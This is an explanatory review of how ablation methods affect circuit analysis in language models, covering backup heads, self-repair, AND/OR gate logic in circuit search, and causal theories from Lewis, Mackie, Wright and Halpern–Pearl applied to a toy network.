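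One experiment on factual recall in GPT-2 XL used 145 pairs of prompts and restored MLP layers in groups. With noise, the effect peaked clearly around layer 16, but with word replacement the peak was barely visible. Across group sizes, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with replacement. On some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, however, word replacement gave the more concentrated result, so noise doesn't always exaggerate the effect.

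Word replacement and noise picked out different heads on the indirect-object task. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the network's mechanisms as well as removing information, and they looked for signs of this on 500 prompts. The name mover heads normally give the correct name 0.58 of their attention. They kept this pattern after word replacement, with the two names' roles exchanged, but after noise they gave one name 0.26 and the other 0.21.

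Zhang and Nanda then restored the heads that steer attention away from the repeated name. This recovered the whole logit difference after word replacement (1.04, where 1 is full recovery) but only 0.49 of it after noise. With a threshold of 0.9, these heads would count as sufficient after word replacement but not after noise. Noise also made one first-layer head appear harmful, although that head helps on ordinary prompts by detecting the repeated name. Zhang and Nanda recommend word replacement whenever a suitable word exists, because the corrupted prompt is then an ordinary input.

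### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson argue that an ablation can harm performance in two ways. "Deletion" removes information that the network needs. "Spoofing" inserts information that makes the network treat the prompt as a different one, or that conflicts with the rest of the run in a way that never occurred in training. A measure of a component's importance should capture deletion only. They therefore ask how well the network could have done without the component, and replace its activation with the constant that does the least harm:

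a* = the value of a that minimises the average over x in D of L(M(x; A ← a), M(x)).

Here M(x; A ← a) is the network's output on x with A's activation set to a, and the loss L measures how far that output is from the normal output M(x). No formula gives a* directly, so Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent.

They prove that no total ablation has a lower average loss than a*. A total ablation draws its replacement value independently of the prompt, so its average loss is an average over the losses of constants. No constant has a lower loss than a*, so that average can't be lower either. Both ablations delete all the information about x, so if another total ablation raises the loss more than a* does, the excess must be spoofing.

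For GPT-2 Small on the indirect-object task, most of the measured damage was of this avoidable kind. Li and Janson ablated attention heads and MLP layers one at a time. For the median component, the loss under optimal ablation was 11.1% of the loss under zero ablation, 33.0% of that under mean ablation and 17.7% of that under resample ablation. They also compared each method's ranking of the components with the ranking from counterfactual ablation, which they consider the best earlier method when a good matched prompt exists. The rank correlation was 0.907 for optimal ablation, 0.828 for resample, 0.825 for mean and 0.590 for zero.

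Optimal ablation also makes small circuits look more faithful. When Li and Janson searched for circuits of 1,000 connections, the best one under optimal ablation had 32% lower loss than the best under counterfactual ablation, 62% lower than the best under mean ablation, and 88% lower than the best under resampling.

Suppose the example network's dataset again has equal numbers of target and corrupted prompts. Mean-ablating P alone changes the sum on a corrupted prompt from 1 to 1.5, which flips the answer. Setting P to 0 doesn't change the answer on either kind of prompt, because Q alone is enough to preserve it. The damage from mean ablation is therefore all spoofing. Fixing both P and Q at any constants makes the network give the same answer on both kinds of prompt, so the pair is necessary.

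On target prompts alone, though, setting both detectors to 1 reproduces the normal run exactly, so nothing counts as necessary under optimal ablation, because the constant supplies the answer. This is less likely on the indirect-object task, where the correct name changes from prompt to prompt, but it's a serious risk when every prompt in the dataset has the same answer.

Optimal ablation is a strict test of necessity and a lenient test of sufficiency. If the dataset, loss and threshold are held fixed, a component that is necessary under optimal ablation is necessary under every total ablation, and a circuit that is sufficient under at least one total ablation is sufficient under optimal ablation.

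### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) measured the faithfulness of four indirect-object circuits in GPT-2 Small under three kinds of ablation. One circuit comes from Wang and colleagues, and three search algorithms produced the others. The scores use the formula with the empty-circuit baseline, so 1 is a perfect match with the full model and higher scores overshoot it.

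| Circuit | Mean | Resample | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 0.956 | 0.644 | 0.906 |
| ACDC | 1.167 | 0.887 | 0.869 |
| EAP-IG | 0.987 | 0.905 | 0.985 |
| Edge Pruning | 1.486 | 1.002 | 0.971 |

The Edge Pruning circuit is the worst match under mean ablation and the best under resampling. The comparison isn't entirely even, because Zhang and colleagues chose the EAP-IG and Edge Pruning circuits partly for their faithfulness under resampling. Still, someone who saw only one column could trust the wrong circuit. The first row also shows that optimal ablation doesn't give the highest score on every metric. Its constants minimise a loss over the whole output, while these scores measure a logit difference.

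Zhang and colleagues also checked whether each circuit reproduces the network's mistakes, using 884 errors from 100,000 test prompts. The circuit of Wang and colleagues reproduced 15.2% of them under mean ablation, 40.6% under resampling and 10.0% under optimal ablation. But resampling also lowered agreement on the prompts the network answers correctly, from 99.5% to 91.2%. Because each prompt has only two candidate names, a circuit that makes more mistakes will match more of the network's mistakes by chance.

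Newer models show large disagreements too. Senthil Kumar (2026), in *Circuit Condensation*, trained models to preserve a behaviour with far fewer connections, using resample ablation on the others. Switching to mean ablation reduced the accuracy of a 64-connection docstring circuit in Gemma-3-1B to zero. The same happened to a 512-connection circuit in Llama-3.2-3B, but one of equal size in the smaller Llama-3.2-1B kept an accuracy of 0.92. The two circuits that failed leave out about 98% and 97% of their models' connections, and the one that survived leaves out 94%. Senthil Kumar suggests that sensitivity to the ablation method grows with the share of the network ablated. Three circuits are weak evidence for this, but he found similar sensitivity in circuits from models without the extra training.

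Other studies find almost no disagreement between zero and mean ablation. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) tested necessity on six tasks in five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. They ablated a modest share of the components and subtracted the damage caused by ablating a random set of the same size. For circuits made of heads and MLP layers, the drops in accuracy under zero and mean ablation had a correlation of 0.97. Average necessity for circuits found with EAP-IG was 0.56 under zero ablation and 0.59 under mean ablation. Subtracting the damage from the random set probably removes much of the general disruption that zeros cause, which would help explain the agreement. The agreement was weaker for circuits of individual neurons, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.86.

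*Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studies prompts whose worked examples give sums that are one too high. Ablating the heads responsible for the extra 1 reduced accuracy on the off-by-one answers to 0% and raised accuracy on the ordinary sums to 100%. The result was the same whether the replacement was zero, a mean over ordinary additions or a value chosen for each prompt. This would be expected if the heads contribute little during ordinary addition, since all three replacements then remove the same thing.

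The three methods can still disagree when the ablated set is small. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranks the heads of GPT-2 Small to find the backup heads in the indirect-object circuit. It scores each ranking by the chance that a random backup head ranks above a random other head. Rankings based on ablating one head at a time scored 0.603 with zeros, 0.691 with resampled values and 0.753 with means. A ranking that accounts for how heads act in combination scored between 0.941 and 0.974, whichever replacement value was used. Part of the apparent sensitivity to the replacement value may therefore come from testing redundant heads one at a time.

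Zero ablation can favour the wrong components in sufficiency tests. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) kept selected heads of Llama-3B active and set all the others to zero. For several languages, a comparison set labelled "near-zero" preserved more accuracy than the proposed circuit, although ablating that set did much less damage than ablating the circuit. The paper suggests that other heads can do the same work, or that zeroing also removed heads that interfere with it.

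The ablation method can also affect which circuit a search returns. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) changed two settings of EAP-IG on a Llama model, one of which was whether to replace activations with means or with values from another prompt. The resulting circuit overlapped very little with the typical one (0.086, where 1 means identical). Because both settings changed, this figure doesn't isolate the effect of the ablation value.

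### Is one value correct?

The usual objection to zero ablation is that it takes the network "off distribution", into states that never occur in normal operation. If a component never outputs zero, later components receive an input that training did not prepare them for, and they may fail for that reason alone. An Alignment Forum post, *how to think about activation patching*, contrasts isolating a circuit with breaking performance for "boring reasons like throwing the model off distribution". Heimersheim and Nanda note that zero has no special meaning for an activation and consider the mean "slightly more principled".

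Mean and resample ablation can also take the network off distribution. P never outputs its mean of 0.5. The component does produce the resampled activation, but that activation may conflict with everything else in the run. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that common interventions often move a network's representations away from their natural distribution. They regard only some of these shifts as harmful, so showing that an ablation is off distribution isn't enough to discredit its result.

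Gao and colleagues acknowledge similar criticisms of mean ablation, including that it removes variation the network may depend on. They used it anyway, partly because a test with sampled values was much harder for their circuits to pass. This is a weak reason, since it amounts to choosing the easier test. A better reason is their report that mean ablation leads to much more complete circuits than patching between prompts.

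The main objection to resampling is that it pushes the network towards a particular wrong answer. Miller and colleagues found this in Pythia-2.8B, a model that can name the sport of famous football, basketball and baseball players. Mean-ablating the whole network gave roughly the 33% accuracy expected from guessing. Resampling the whole network gave 0%, because the corrupted prompt always named a player of a different sport. The proposed circuit also scored 0% under resampling. A score below chance means that resampling added a wrong answer as well as removing the right one. The same thing happens on a smaller scale when an experimenter resamples P and Q, and the network answers "no" because that is its normal answer to the corrupted prompt.

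The indirect-object circuit performs worse under resample ablation than under mean ablation, so it's risky to assume that resampling will give a circuit the higher score. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), however, describes resample ablation as an upper bound on how well a circuit performs alone.

Miller and colleagues don't think any single ablation value is correct. They write, "The task cannot be separated from the ablation methodology." They recommend zero ablation if the indirect-object circuit should include whatever makes the network output a name at all, and mean ablation if the circuit only has to choose the right name. A researcher who doesn't want to choose can require the verdict to hold for a continuous range of values, but showing this takes a proof rather than a few runs.

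They support this view with a tiny transformer compiled from a program, so its algorithm is known. At each position, it outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One connection carries only token positions, which are the same for every input. Like K, this connection is necessary under zero ablation but not under resampling. Earlier researchers had defined the true circuit by zero ablation and then graded three search algorithms that relied on resampling, so the algorithms seemed to miss part of it. When Miller and colleagues adapted two of the algorithms to work on connections and graded all three against the circuit defined by resampling, all three recovered it perfectly.

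Their view seems right, but zero ablation is an awkward test for constant information. Because K outputs 1 on every prompt, an engineer could delete it, lower the threshold from 1.4 to 0.4 and leave every normal answer unchanged. So whether the network has a necessary third component depends on where the designer put a constant. The zero-ablation verdict is still useful to someone who wants to remove K without adjusting anything else. When a head raises the scores of all names, a researcher can avoid the problem by averaging its output over a broader dataset, in which many sentences don't end with a name.

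## What happens when several components can do the same job?

A behaviour can survive the loss of a component because another component does the same job. In GPT-2 Small's indirect-object circuit, for example, Wang and colleagues found backup name mover heads that don't normally copy the name to the output but start to when an experimenter ablates the regular name movers. This complicates the search for a mechanism, because removing some heads changes the circuit being studied.

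### Self-repair in language models

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, looked for the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They compared two measures of a layer's importance. The direct effect is what the layer itself adds to the logit of the predicted token. The total effect is how far that logit falls when the experimenter ablates the layer and runs the later layers on the changed input. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large, since ablating a layer should also disrupt later layers that depend on it.

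McGrath and colleagues gave a language model 1,209 factual statements to complete, such as one about the sport Honus Wagner played. They ablated one attention or MLP layer at a time by replacing its output with its output on other prompts. In their main example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more to the correct answer. They called this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when one is cut off. Some late MLP layers also normally lower the logit of the most likely token, and they lower it less when an earlier attention layer stops raising it. Both effects were strongest at the middle layers, where together they restored about 70% of the lost logit.

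Wang and colleagues suspected that backup heads come from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network. But the Chinchilla model was trained without dropout and still shows backup behavior, so dropout can't be the only cause.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single attention heads instead of whole layers, and used general text instead of one task. They defined

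self-repair = change in the correct token's logit − change in the head's direct effect.

If a head adds 0.5 to the logit, but resample-ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many late heads in several model families showed self-repair on the tokens where they contributed most. The amount varied greatly from token to token, even for one head, and sometimes exceeded the head's original contribution, so ablating a helpful head improved the prediction. Rushing and Nanda conclude that no single percentage describes self-repair, so the 70% from the Chinchilla model shouldn't be applied to individual heads.

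Some of this repair comes from LayerNorm rather than from a backup component. LayerNorm rescales the residual stream to a standard size before the transformer computes the logits. The output of a head that strongly supports the correct token usually points in the same direction as the rest of the stream. Removing it makes the stream smaller, so the rescaling magnifies what remains, including other support for the correct token. By a rough estimate, this restored about 30% of a head's direct effect on average. For one head in Pythia-160M, the rescaling magnified the remaining logits on 91% of the tested tokens under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. The choice of ablation can therefore affect how redundant a head appears.

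Self-repair can also come from "erasure". Suppose a head adds x to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7x. Ablating the head removes both contributions, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. The other 0.7x counts as self-repair, although no other component has done the head's job. Rushing and Nanda found that a few neurons often accounted for much of the repair in the last MLP layer, but these neurons differed between prompts.

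The backup name movers look more like real substitutes. They sometimes copy names on general text without any ablation. They also start copying names on the indirect-object task if an experimenter gives them the residual stream that the name movers read. Rushing and Nanda speculate that several heads can respond to the same signal that a name is needed, and that the first to respond usually also signals that the job is done. They mention apparent exceptions, such as induction heads, which continue repeated sequences and don't seem to show self-repair.

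Newer models have a related mechanism. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what adjacent layers add to the residual stream in seven families of open models. In five of them, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, each layer partly reverses what the previous layer added. The cosine similarity between adjacent contributions averages about −0.2, where 0 means unrelated directions and −1 means opposite ones. The reversal occurs on nearly every token in ordinary runs, mostly in the first two-thirds of the layers. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models don't show it.

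When Patrawala and colleagues changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer adjusted its correction to match. Ablating a layer in these models should therefore also remove some of the correction, making the layer look less important than its direct effect suggests. They didn't measure how much of an ablated behaviour returns, so this is a prediction from their result.

### AND gates and OR gates

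Heimersheim and Nanda suggest thinking of a component and its backup as inputs to an OR gate, which they compare with an AND gate. In their example, components A and B feed into C, and only C connects to the output. All three components have the value 1 on the target prompt and 0 on the corrupted prompt.

With an AND gate, C is 1 only if A and B are both 1. Noising A on the target prompt gives C the inputs 0 and 1, so C becomes 0 and the behaviour fails. Noising B has the same effect. Denoising A on the corrupted prompt gives C the inputs 1 and 0, so C stays 0. Denoising B also leaves C at 0, so C is the only one of the three that restores the behaviour when denoised by itself.

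With an OR gate, the output C is 1 if either input is 1, as with P and Q in the example network. Noising only one input therefore changes nothing, but denoising either one restores the behaviour.

| Gate | Found by noising one at a time | Found by denoising one at a time |
|---|---|---|
| C = A AND B | A, B and C | C |
| C = A OR B | C | A, B and C |

The example network also contains an AND gate. Reaching the threshold of 1.4 requires both the OR gate's output and K, so the answer is "yes" when (P OR Q) AND K is true. Patching still misses K because K is constant.

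Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, turn this comparison into a method for finding circuits. They add an ADDER gate, in which each input contributes separately to a sum. If the inputs are 1 and 1.5, the sum is 2.5, and removing either input lowers it without bringing it to zero. Noising and denoising both detect each input, because each changes the sum whatever the other is doing. This gives their first corollary:

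- Noising finds all the connections into AND and ADDER gates, but not all those into OR gates.
- Denoising finds all the connections into OR and ADDER gates, but not all those into AND gates.

Their second corollary concerns the smallest circuits that pass two tests, faithfulness and completeness. They define completeness more simply than Wang and colleagues did. A circuit is complete if removing it from the full network does as much damage as possible, so the test checks whether the circuit's components are necessary as a group.

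| Test | AND gates | OR gates | ADDER gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | All connections | Any one connection | All connections |
| Completeness, as Chen and colleagues define it | Any one connection | All connections | All connections |

An AND gate works only if all its inputs are present, whereas an OR gate works if any one of them is. A circuit that contains only one of two alternatives can therefore be sufficient without being necessary, because the other alternative can still do the job when that circuit is removed.

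The completeness half of the corollary holds only when each gate feeds directly into the output. Chen and colleagues state this assumption, but their own example does not meet it, because an AND gate and an OR gate, each with two inputs, feed into an ADDER gate called C. By the corollary, the smallest complete circuit has five of the six connections. But cutting only the two connections into C stops everything upstream from reaching the output, so those two already form a complete circuit.

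### Combining both directions

Most search algorithms use noising, so they tend to miss at least part of every OR gate. ACDC, for example, tests connections one after another and leaves each unimportant one noised. Suppose it tests P's connection first. The answer stays "yes" because of Q, so ACDC discards P. Noising Q as well then changes the answer to "no", so ACDC keeps Q. If it had tested Q first, it would have kept P instead. EAP estimates each connection's effect with all the others intact, so it finds neither.

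Chen and colleagues run each algorithm in both directions and combine the results. They label a connection AND if only noising finds it, OR if only denoising finds it, and ADDER if both do. Unless the two searches return circuits of similar size, many ADDER connections get the wrong label. Even then, labels can be wrong. In the example just described, noising keeps Q, while denoising keeps P and Q. The rule would label Q an ADDER connection and P an OR connection, although they enter the same gate in the same way.

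In tests on GPT-2 Small with three tasks and circuits of 100 to 5,000 connections, removing the combined circuits harmed performance more than removing circuits of the same size found by noising alone. The difference was largest for EAP, as the theory predicts. The combined circuits were about as faithful as the noising-only circuits, except with EAP, where they were more faithful. Circuits found by denoising alone were less faithful.

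The combined method also gave more consistent results. Chen and colleagues extracted 30 circuits with different random seeds and counted the connections on which each pair differed. For indirect-object circuits of 1,000 connections, pairs found by noising alone differed on about 90 more connections than pairs found by the combined method when using an algorithm called Edge Pruning, and on 22 more when using ACDC. This fits the idea that a noising search picks arbitrarily among the inputs of an OR gate.

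The recovered gates also fit what is known about the heads. OR gates mostly joined heads with the same function, such as several induction heads feeding one later head, while AND gates usually joined heads with different functions. Chen and colleagues concede that their contribution is mainly theoretical, since the combined circuits are generally no more faithful than the old ones.

### A backup that is normally silent

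Chen and colleagues also state that any circuit can be represented as a combination of their three gates. A backup that is active only when another component is silent is a counterexample. Take the example network and replace Q with a backup, R, which outputs 1 only if the prompt is a target prompt and P outputs 0. If T is 1 on target prompts and 0 on corrupted prompts, then

R = T AND (NOT P).

Raising an input to AND, OR or addition never lowers the output, and the same is true of any combination of them. No such combination can compute R, because on a target prompt R falls from 1 to 0 when P rises from 0 to 1. McGrath and colleagues used the same kind of function as a toy model of the Hydra effect.

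The three gates still describe the network's answers, because P OR R always equals P OR T, but they leave out the connection through which P switches R off. That connection is part of the mechanism that a circuit is supposed to describe. An ADDER gate could represent it if the gate were allowed to subtract, so that R = T − P. But removing a connection could then raise the sum, and the proof for ADDER gates assumes that removing one lowers it.

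The missing NOT matters in experiments. The network now computes max(P, R) + K, and the threshold for "yes" is still 1.4. On an ordinary target prompt, P is 1 and R is 0.

| Set | Sum after noising | Answer | Sum after denoising | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {P} | 2 | "yes" | 2 | "yes" |
| {R} | 2 | "yes" | 1 | "no" |
| {P, R} | 1 | "no" | 2 | "yes" |

Noising P switches on the backup, R, so the answer stays the same. Noising R changes nothing because its activation was already 0. Denoising identifies P but not R, because R's activation on the target prompt is 0 and copying it restores nothing. In an OR gate, denoising would have identified both. The comparison with an OR gate therefore holds when both components are active, but not when one is a backup that is inactive on ordinary runs. Philosophers call the first case overdetermination and the second preemption.

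R can still produce the behaviour by itself. If the experimenter resamples P and K from the corrupted prompt and lets R respond to the target prompt, R outputs 1 and the answer is "yes". R is therefore sufficient in isolation but not sufficient to restore the behaviour. The neuron in the "Nobel Peace Prize" example was the opposite case.

Patching connections instead of whole components, as Chen and colleagues do, changes the result for P but not for R. If the experimenter noises only the connection from P to the output, R still receives P's normal signal and stays at 0, so the answer changes to "no". Denoising the same connection restores "yes", so it would be an ADDER connection under the labelling rule. The connection from R to the output carries a 0 on both prompts, so neither noising nor denoising identifies it.

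### The number of combinations

Measuring how other components change after an ablation takes little compute and can reveal a silent backup. McGrath and colleagues found backups by ablating one layer and measuring how every later layer's contribution changed. In the example, R's activation would rise from 0 to 1 when P is noised. This method misses an active duplicate such as Q, whose output is 1 both before and after, but denoising finds it.

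These tests can fail even when used together. Suppose a behaviour requires (A₁ OR A₂) AND (B₁ OR B₂), and all four components are active on the target prompt. Noising any one component doesn't remove the behaviour, because the other component in its pair still works. Denoising any one doesn't restore the behaviour, because it satisfies only one side of the AND. Ablating one component also doesn't change the activations of the others. Every test of a single component is therefore negative, although removing A₁ and A₂ together would destroy the behaviour.

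If k components can each do a job alone, an experimenter has to noise all k at once to see that the job matters. GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three. A researcher who has tested every head and every pair can still miss a job that three heads can each do alone. Testing every combination is impractical because n components have 2ⁿ subsets, which is about 2 × 10⁴³ for 144 heads. Even the 26 heads of the indirect-object circuit have about 67 million subsets.

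### Removing a circuit and searching again

Another strategy is to remove a whole circuit and search the rest of the model for a backup. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* did this in GPT-2 Small, Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3 4B. The task uses pairs such as "The victim was examined by the", which calls for a person, and "The victim was blinded by the", which calls for a thing or an event. The metric is the average logit of several hundred nouns for people minus that of several hundred nouns for inanimate things.

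The researchers ranked the connections by their estimated importance and kept the smallest group that restored at least 85% of the difference between the two prompts. This group contained 1.74% of the connections in Qwen and 7% to 13% in the other models. To check that the severe damage from ablating the top 20 connections was specific to them, the researchers also ablated other groups of 20 from the top 200. In Qwen, faithfulness was 0.015 after ablating the top 20 and 0.583 after ablating the most damaging alternative group. The gap was similarly large in the other models.

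They then removed the full circuit and ran the search again. The best remaining circuit had a faithfulness of less than 0.001 in every model. When they removed only the top 20 connections, the best remaining circuit had a faithfulness between 0.016 and 0.056. The paper concludes that there is no strong, compact backup under this procedure, but acknowledges that a different metric or dataset, or a much larger set of connections, might reveal one.

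The second search adds less evidence than it seems to. If there were a working backup, the behaviour would have continued when the researchers ablated the top 20 connections, and it did not. The two experiments gave almost the same scores. In Gemma, faithfulness was 0.056 both after the ablation and for the best circuit found afterwards. A new search could find a much more faithful circuit only if some of the remaining connections were suppressing the backup.

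The result also depends on where the removed connections are in the network. The connection from the input to the first MLP layer was among the highest ranked, and that layer seems to prepare information about the verb for later layers. If that connection was removed, any later backup that relies on the same information would have failed too. The experiment is good evidence that the top 20 connections are necessary as a group, but it doesn't show that each later component lacks a substitute.

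### Different circuits for one behaviour

If several components of a network can do the same job, a search algorithm may return a different circuit each time. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* measured this variation in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. In the task, the input is a sequence such as "A B C D", then some unrelated words, then "A B C", and the model has to continue with "D". The researchers tested five sets of words: four grouped by how common the words are in Pythia's training data, and a control set drawn from all four groups. They ran ACDC three times for each set and model, which gave 75 circuits.

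The circuits worked almost as well on other bands as on their own. Circuits from different bands did overlap slightly less than circuits from the same band, which could suggest that the models process rare and common words differently. But when connections that appeared in only one band's circuits were added to the connections common to all conditions, accuracy on the other bands rose by 81% to 97% as much as on the band they came from. The paper calls this "phantom specialization".

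The tests can detect a real difference between circuits. The researchers trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and ablations confirmed that the rules used different components in six of these models. In those six, the tests showed that the circuits for the two rules differed in both structure and function. A smaller study of subject–verb agreement in the Pythia models gave the same result as the copying task.

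Circuits also differed when the band stayed the same. In the largest Pythia model, only 21% to 27% of connections appeared in all three runs. Yet circuits from different runs did equally well on each other's test data. The researchers think that ACDC has to select among redundant routes and that small changes in the input determine which ones it keeps, much as the order of testing determined the choice between P and Q.

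Despite these differences, removing any one of the 75 circuits reduced accuracy to zero or almost zero. Unless something in the remaining network was suppressing a completely separate second circuit, each of the 75 must therefore share at least one connection with every other sufficient circuit. Logicians call such a set of connections a hitting set.

The original example network has the same pattern under zero ablation. {P, K} and {Q, K} are both sufficient, and removing either set gives "no" because both contain K. But K alone isn't sufficient, because P or Q is also needed. Similarly, in the Pythia models, the connections common to all five conditions recovered 71% of the full circuit's accuracy in the smallest model but only 14% in the largest. Connections found in at least three conditions recovered at least 99% in every model above 70 million parameters. Keeping only what all the circuits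 share can therefore discard every route through an OR gate, even though the behaviour needs one of them.

The choice of which connections to keep when testing a circuit can hide these differences. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of each component in the circuit, including those the search didn't select. In the largest Pythia model, this raised the accuracy of the connections common to all five conditions by 85 percentage points, so an insufficient set looked almost sufficient.

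## What does the literature on causation say about redundant causes?

Ablating a component to see whether the behaviour stops is a form of what lawyers call the but-for test, which counts something as a cause if the effect would not have happened without it. The philosopher David Lewis built the best-known counterfactual theory of causation on this idea in 1973. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*, doubts about how the theory handled preemption later led him to revise it radically. Attention heads with backups raise the same doubts about ablation. Philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists have proposed several other definitions, which differ on P, Q and K.

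### But-for dependence

For Lewis, an event E causally depends on an event C if E would have occurred had C occurred, and would not have occurred had C not occurred. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, restates this test for variables. X = x is a but-for cause of an outcome if X took the value x, the outcome occurred, and setting X to some other value x′ would have prevented it. The test concerns actual causation, meaning the causes of one particular event, such as a network's answer on one prompt. A score averaged over a dataset does not identify the causes of any single answer.

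On a target prompt, setting just one of P and Q to 0 leaves the answer at "yes" because the other is still active. So neither detector is a but-for cause of the answer, although they are the only components that respond differently to target and corrupted prompts. The usual example of such overdetermination is two children, Suzy and Billy, whose rocks hit a bottle at the same moment, each hard enough to shatter it. By the but-for test, neither throw caused the bottle to break.

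The test also fails in cases of preemption. Suppose Suzy's rock shatters the bottle a moment before Billy's would have. The backup R from the previous section, which P suppresses, is like Billy's rock. Noising P therefore doesn't change the result, even though P's output takes the sum over the threshold on an ordinary run.

Lewis's solution was to count C as a cause of E whenever a chain of dependences connects them. This works for P and R if the middle link is the signal that the output receives from P. The signal depends on P, and the answer depends on the signal, because R would stay suppressed if the signal were lost while P stayed active. Noising only the connection from P to the output removes the signal in this way, and it changes the answer to "no". The solution doesn't work for P and Q, because cutting P's connection leaves Q's signal in place.

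### Necessary parts of sufficient sets

An older tradition starts from what regularly brings about an effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Regularity and Inferential Theories of Causation* (2021) traces it from Hume through Mill and says it lost support after Lewis's paper. Its most useful idea for circuits comes from Mackie's *Causes and Conditions* (1965), which considers a house fire that experts blame on a short circuit. The short circuit wasn't necessary, since an overturned stove could also have started a fire. It wasn't sufficient either, since the fire needed flammable material nearby and no working sprinkler. But it was an indispensable part of a set of conditions that together were sufficient.

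Mackie calls this an INUS condition, an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that is itself unnecessary but sufficient. Formally, A is an INUS condition of E if, for some X and Y,

(A and X) or Y

is necessary and sufficient for E, while neither A nor X is sufficient alone. X stands for the other factors that A needs, and Y for all the other ways in which E could come about.

The example network answers "yes" exactly when (P and K) or (Q and K) is true. P is therefore an INUS condition, with K as X and "Q and K" as Y. By symmetry, Q is also an INUS condition.

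On Mackie's account, saying that A actually caused E usually also implies that A and X were present and that every sufficient condition not involving A was absent. In the case of R, P and K are active and R is silent, so the account gives the intuitive answer that P caused the "yes". When P and Q are both active, neither meets the requirement that other sufficient conditions be absent. Mackie accepts this result. He thinks that if two bullets from a firing squad pass through a man's heart at once, we would hesitate to say that either one caused the death.

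Courts sometimes have to settle the question. The legal scholar Richard Wright proposed in 1985 that a cause is a necessary element of a sufficient set (NESS). *The Utility of the NESS Test of Factual Causation in Scots Law* traces the idea to Mackie and to an almost identical test by Hart and Honoré. *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (2020) quotes Wright as requiring that the set consist of conditions that existed at the time and that the cause be necessary for the set's sufficiency. Wright allows other sufficient sets to be present. P passes the test because {P, K} is sufficient and K alone isn't, and Q passes in the same way with {Q, K}.

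P is "necessary" here only in the sense that {P, K} would not be sufficient without it. The network would still have output "yes" without P. Wright calls this weak necessity, as opposed to the strong necessity of the but-for test. The minimality criterion of Wang and colleagues is close to weak necessity, because the experimenter can remove other components first.

### Halpern's modified definition

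The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl kept the but-for test but allowed other variables to be controlled during it. Their definitions need a causal model, in which each variable has an equation that computes its value from other variables. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) notes that an MLP already has this form. The input is set from outside, and the weights, biases and activation functions supply an equation for every internal neuron.

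Halpern's 2015 version is the simplest. Let u be the context, which for a network is the prompt, and let φ be the outcome. A set of variables X with values x is an actual cause of φ if three conditions hold.

- AC1: in context u, X has the values x and φ occurs.
- AC2: there are a set W of other variables and alternative values x′ for X such that φ fails when X is set to x′ and W is held at the values it actually has in u.
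- AC3: X is minimal, so no smaller subset of it satisfies AC1 and AC2.

Each member of X is "part of a cause". W can be empty, and AC2 is then an ordinary but-for test of the whole set X.

For the "yes" on a target prompt, {P, Q} satisfies all three conditions. Setting both detectors to 0 lowers the sum to 1, and neither detector satisfies AC2 alone. The pair is therefore the cause, and P and Q are each part of it. In a network that needed both detectors, each would be a cause by itself. Halpern considers it an advantage that the definition distinguishes an OR from an AND.

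When R replaces Q, we can choose W to contain only R, whose actual value is 0. Setting P to 0 while holding R at 0 gives a sum of 1, so the answer becomes "no" and P is a cause by itself. R isn't a cause, because switching it on can't turn a "yes" into a "no". R isn't part of a cause either, because {P, R} fails the minimality condition. Halpern treats the bottle example the same way, adding a variable for whether Billy's rock hits and holding it at 0.

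Interpretability researchers already run experiments like this. McGrath and colleagues measured the total effect of an ablation, which includes later layers' responses and is therefore a but-for test. They also measured the direct effect, which excludes those responses, as if everything downstream were frozen. Halpern's definition is more flexible because the frozen set W can contain only some of the later components.

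The original Halpern–Pearl definition of 2001 lets the variables in W take values they didn't actually have. Setting Q to 0 makes the outcome depend on P, so P counts as a full cause, and so does Q. The original AC2 also includes a sufficiency condition to prevent this freedom from creating false causes. φ must still occur when X is back at x and W has its new values, even if any of the remaining variables are reset to their actual values.

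That condition turned out to be too weak. In one of Halpern's examples, a prisoner dies if A loads B's gun and B shoots, or if C loads and shoots another gun. A loads B's gun, B doesn't shoot, and C loads and shoots. The original definition makes A's loading a cause of the death, because the death would have depended on it if B had shot and C hadn't. An updated version from 2005 avoids this result by requiring φ to occur even when only some of the variables in W are set to the new values. The modified definition avoids it more simply, because it doesn't allow B's actual value, "didn't shoot", to be changed.

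The next table compares the verdicts, assuming that every component can take the values 0 and 1.

| Definition | P and Q, both active | P, with R as a silent backup |
|---|---|---|
| But-for | Neither is a cause | Not a cause |
| Mackie's account of "A caused E" | Neither is a cause | Cause |
| NESS | Each is a cause | Cause |
| Original Halpern–Pearl | Each is a cause | Cause |
| Modified Halpern–Pearl | The pair is the cause | Cause |

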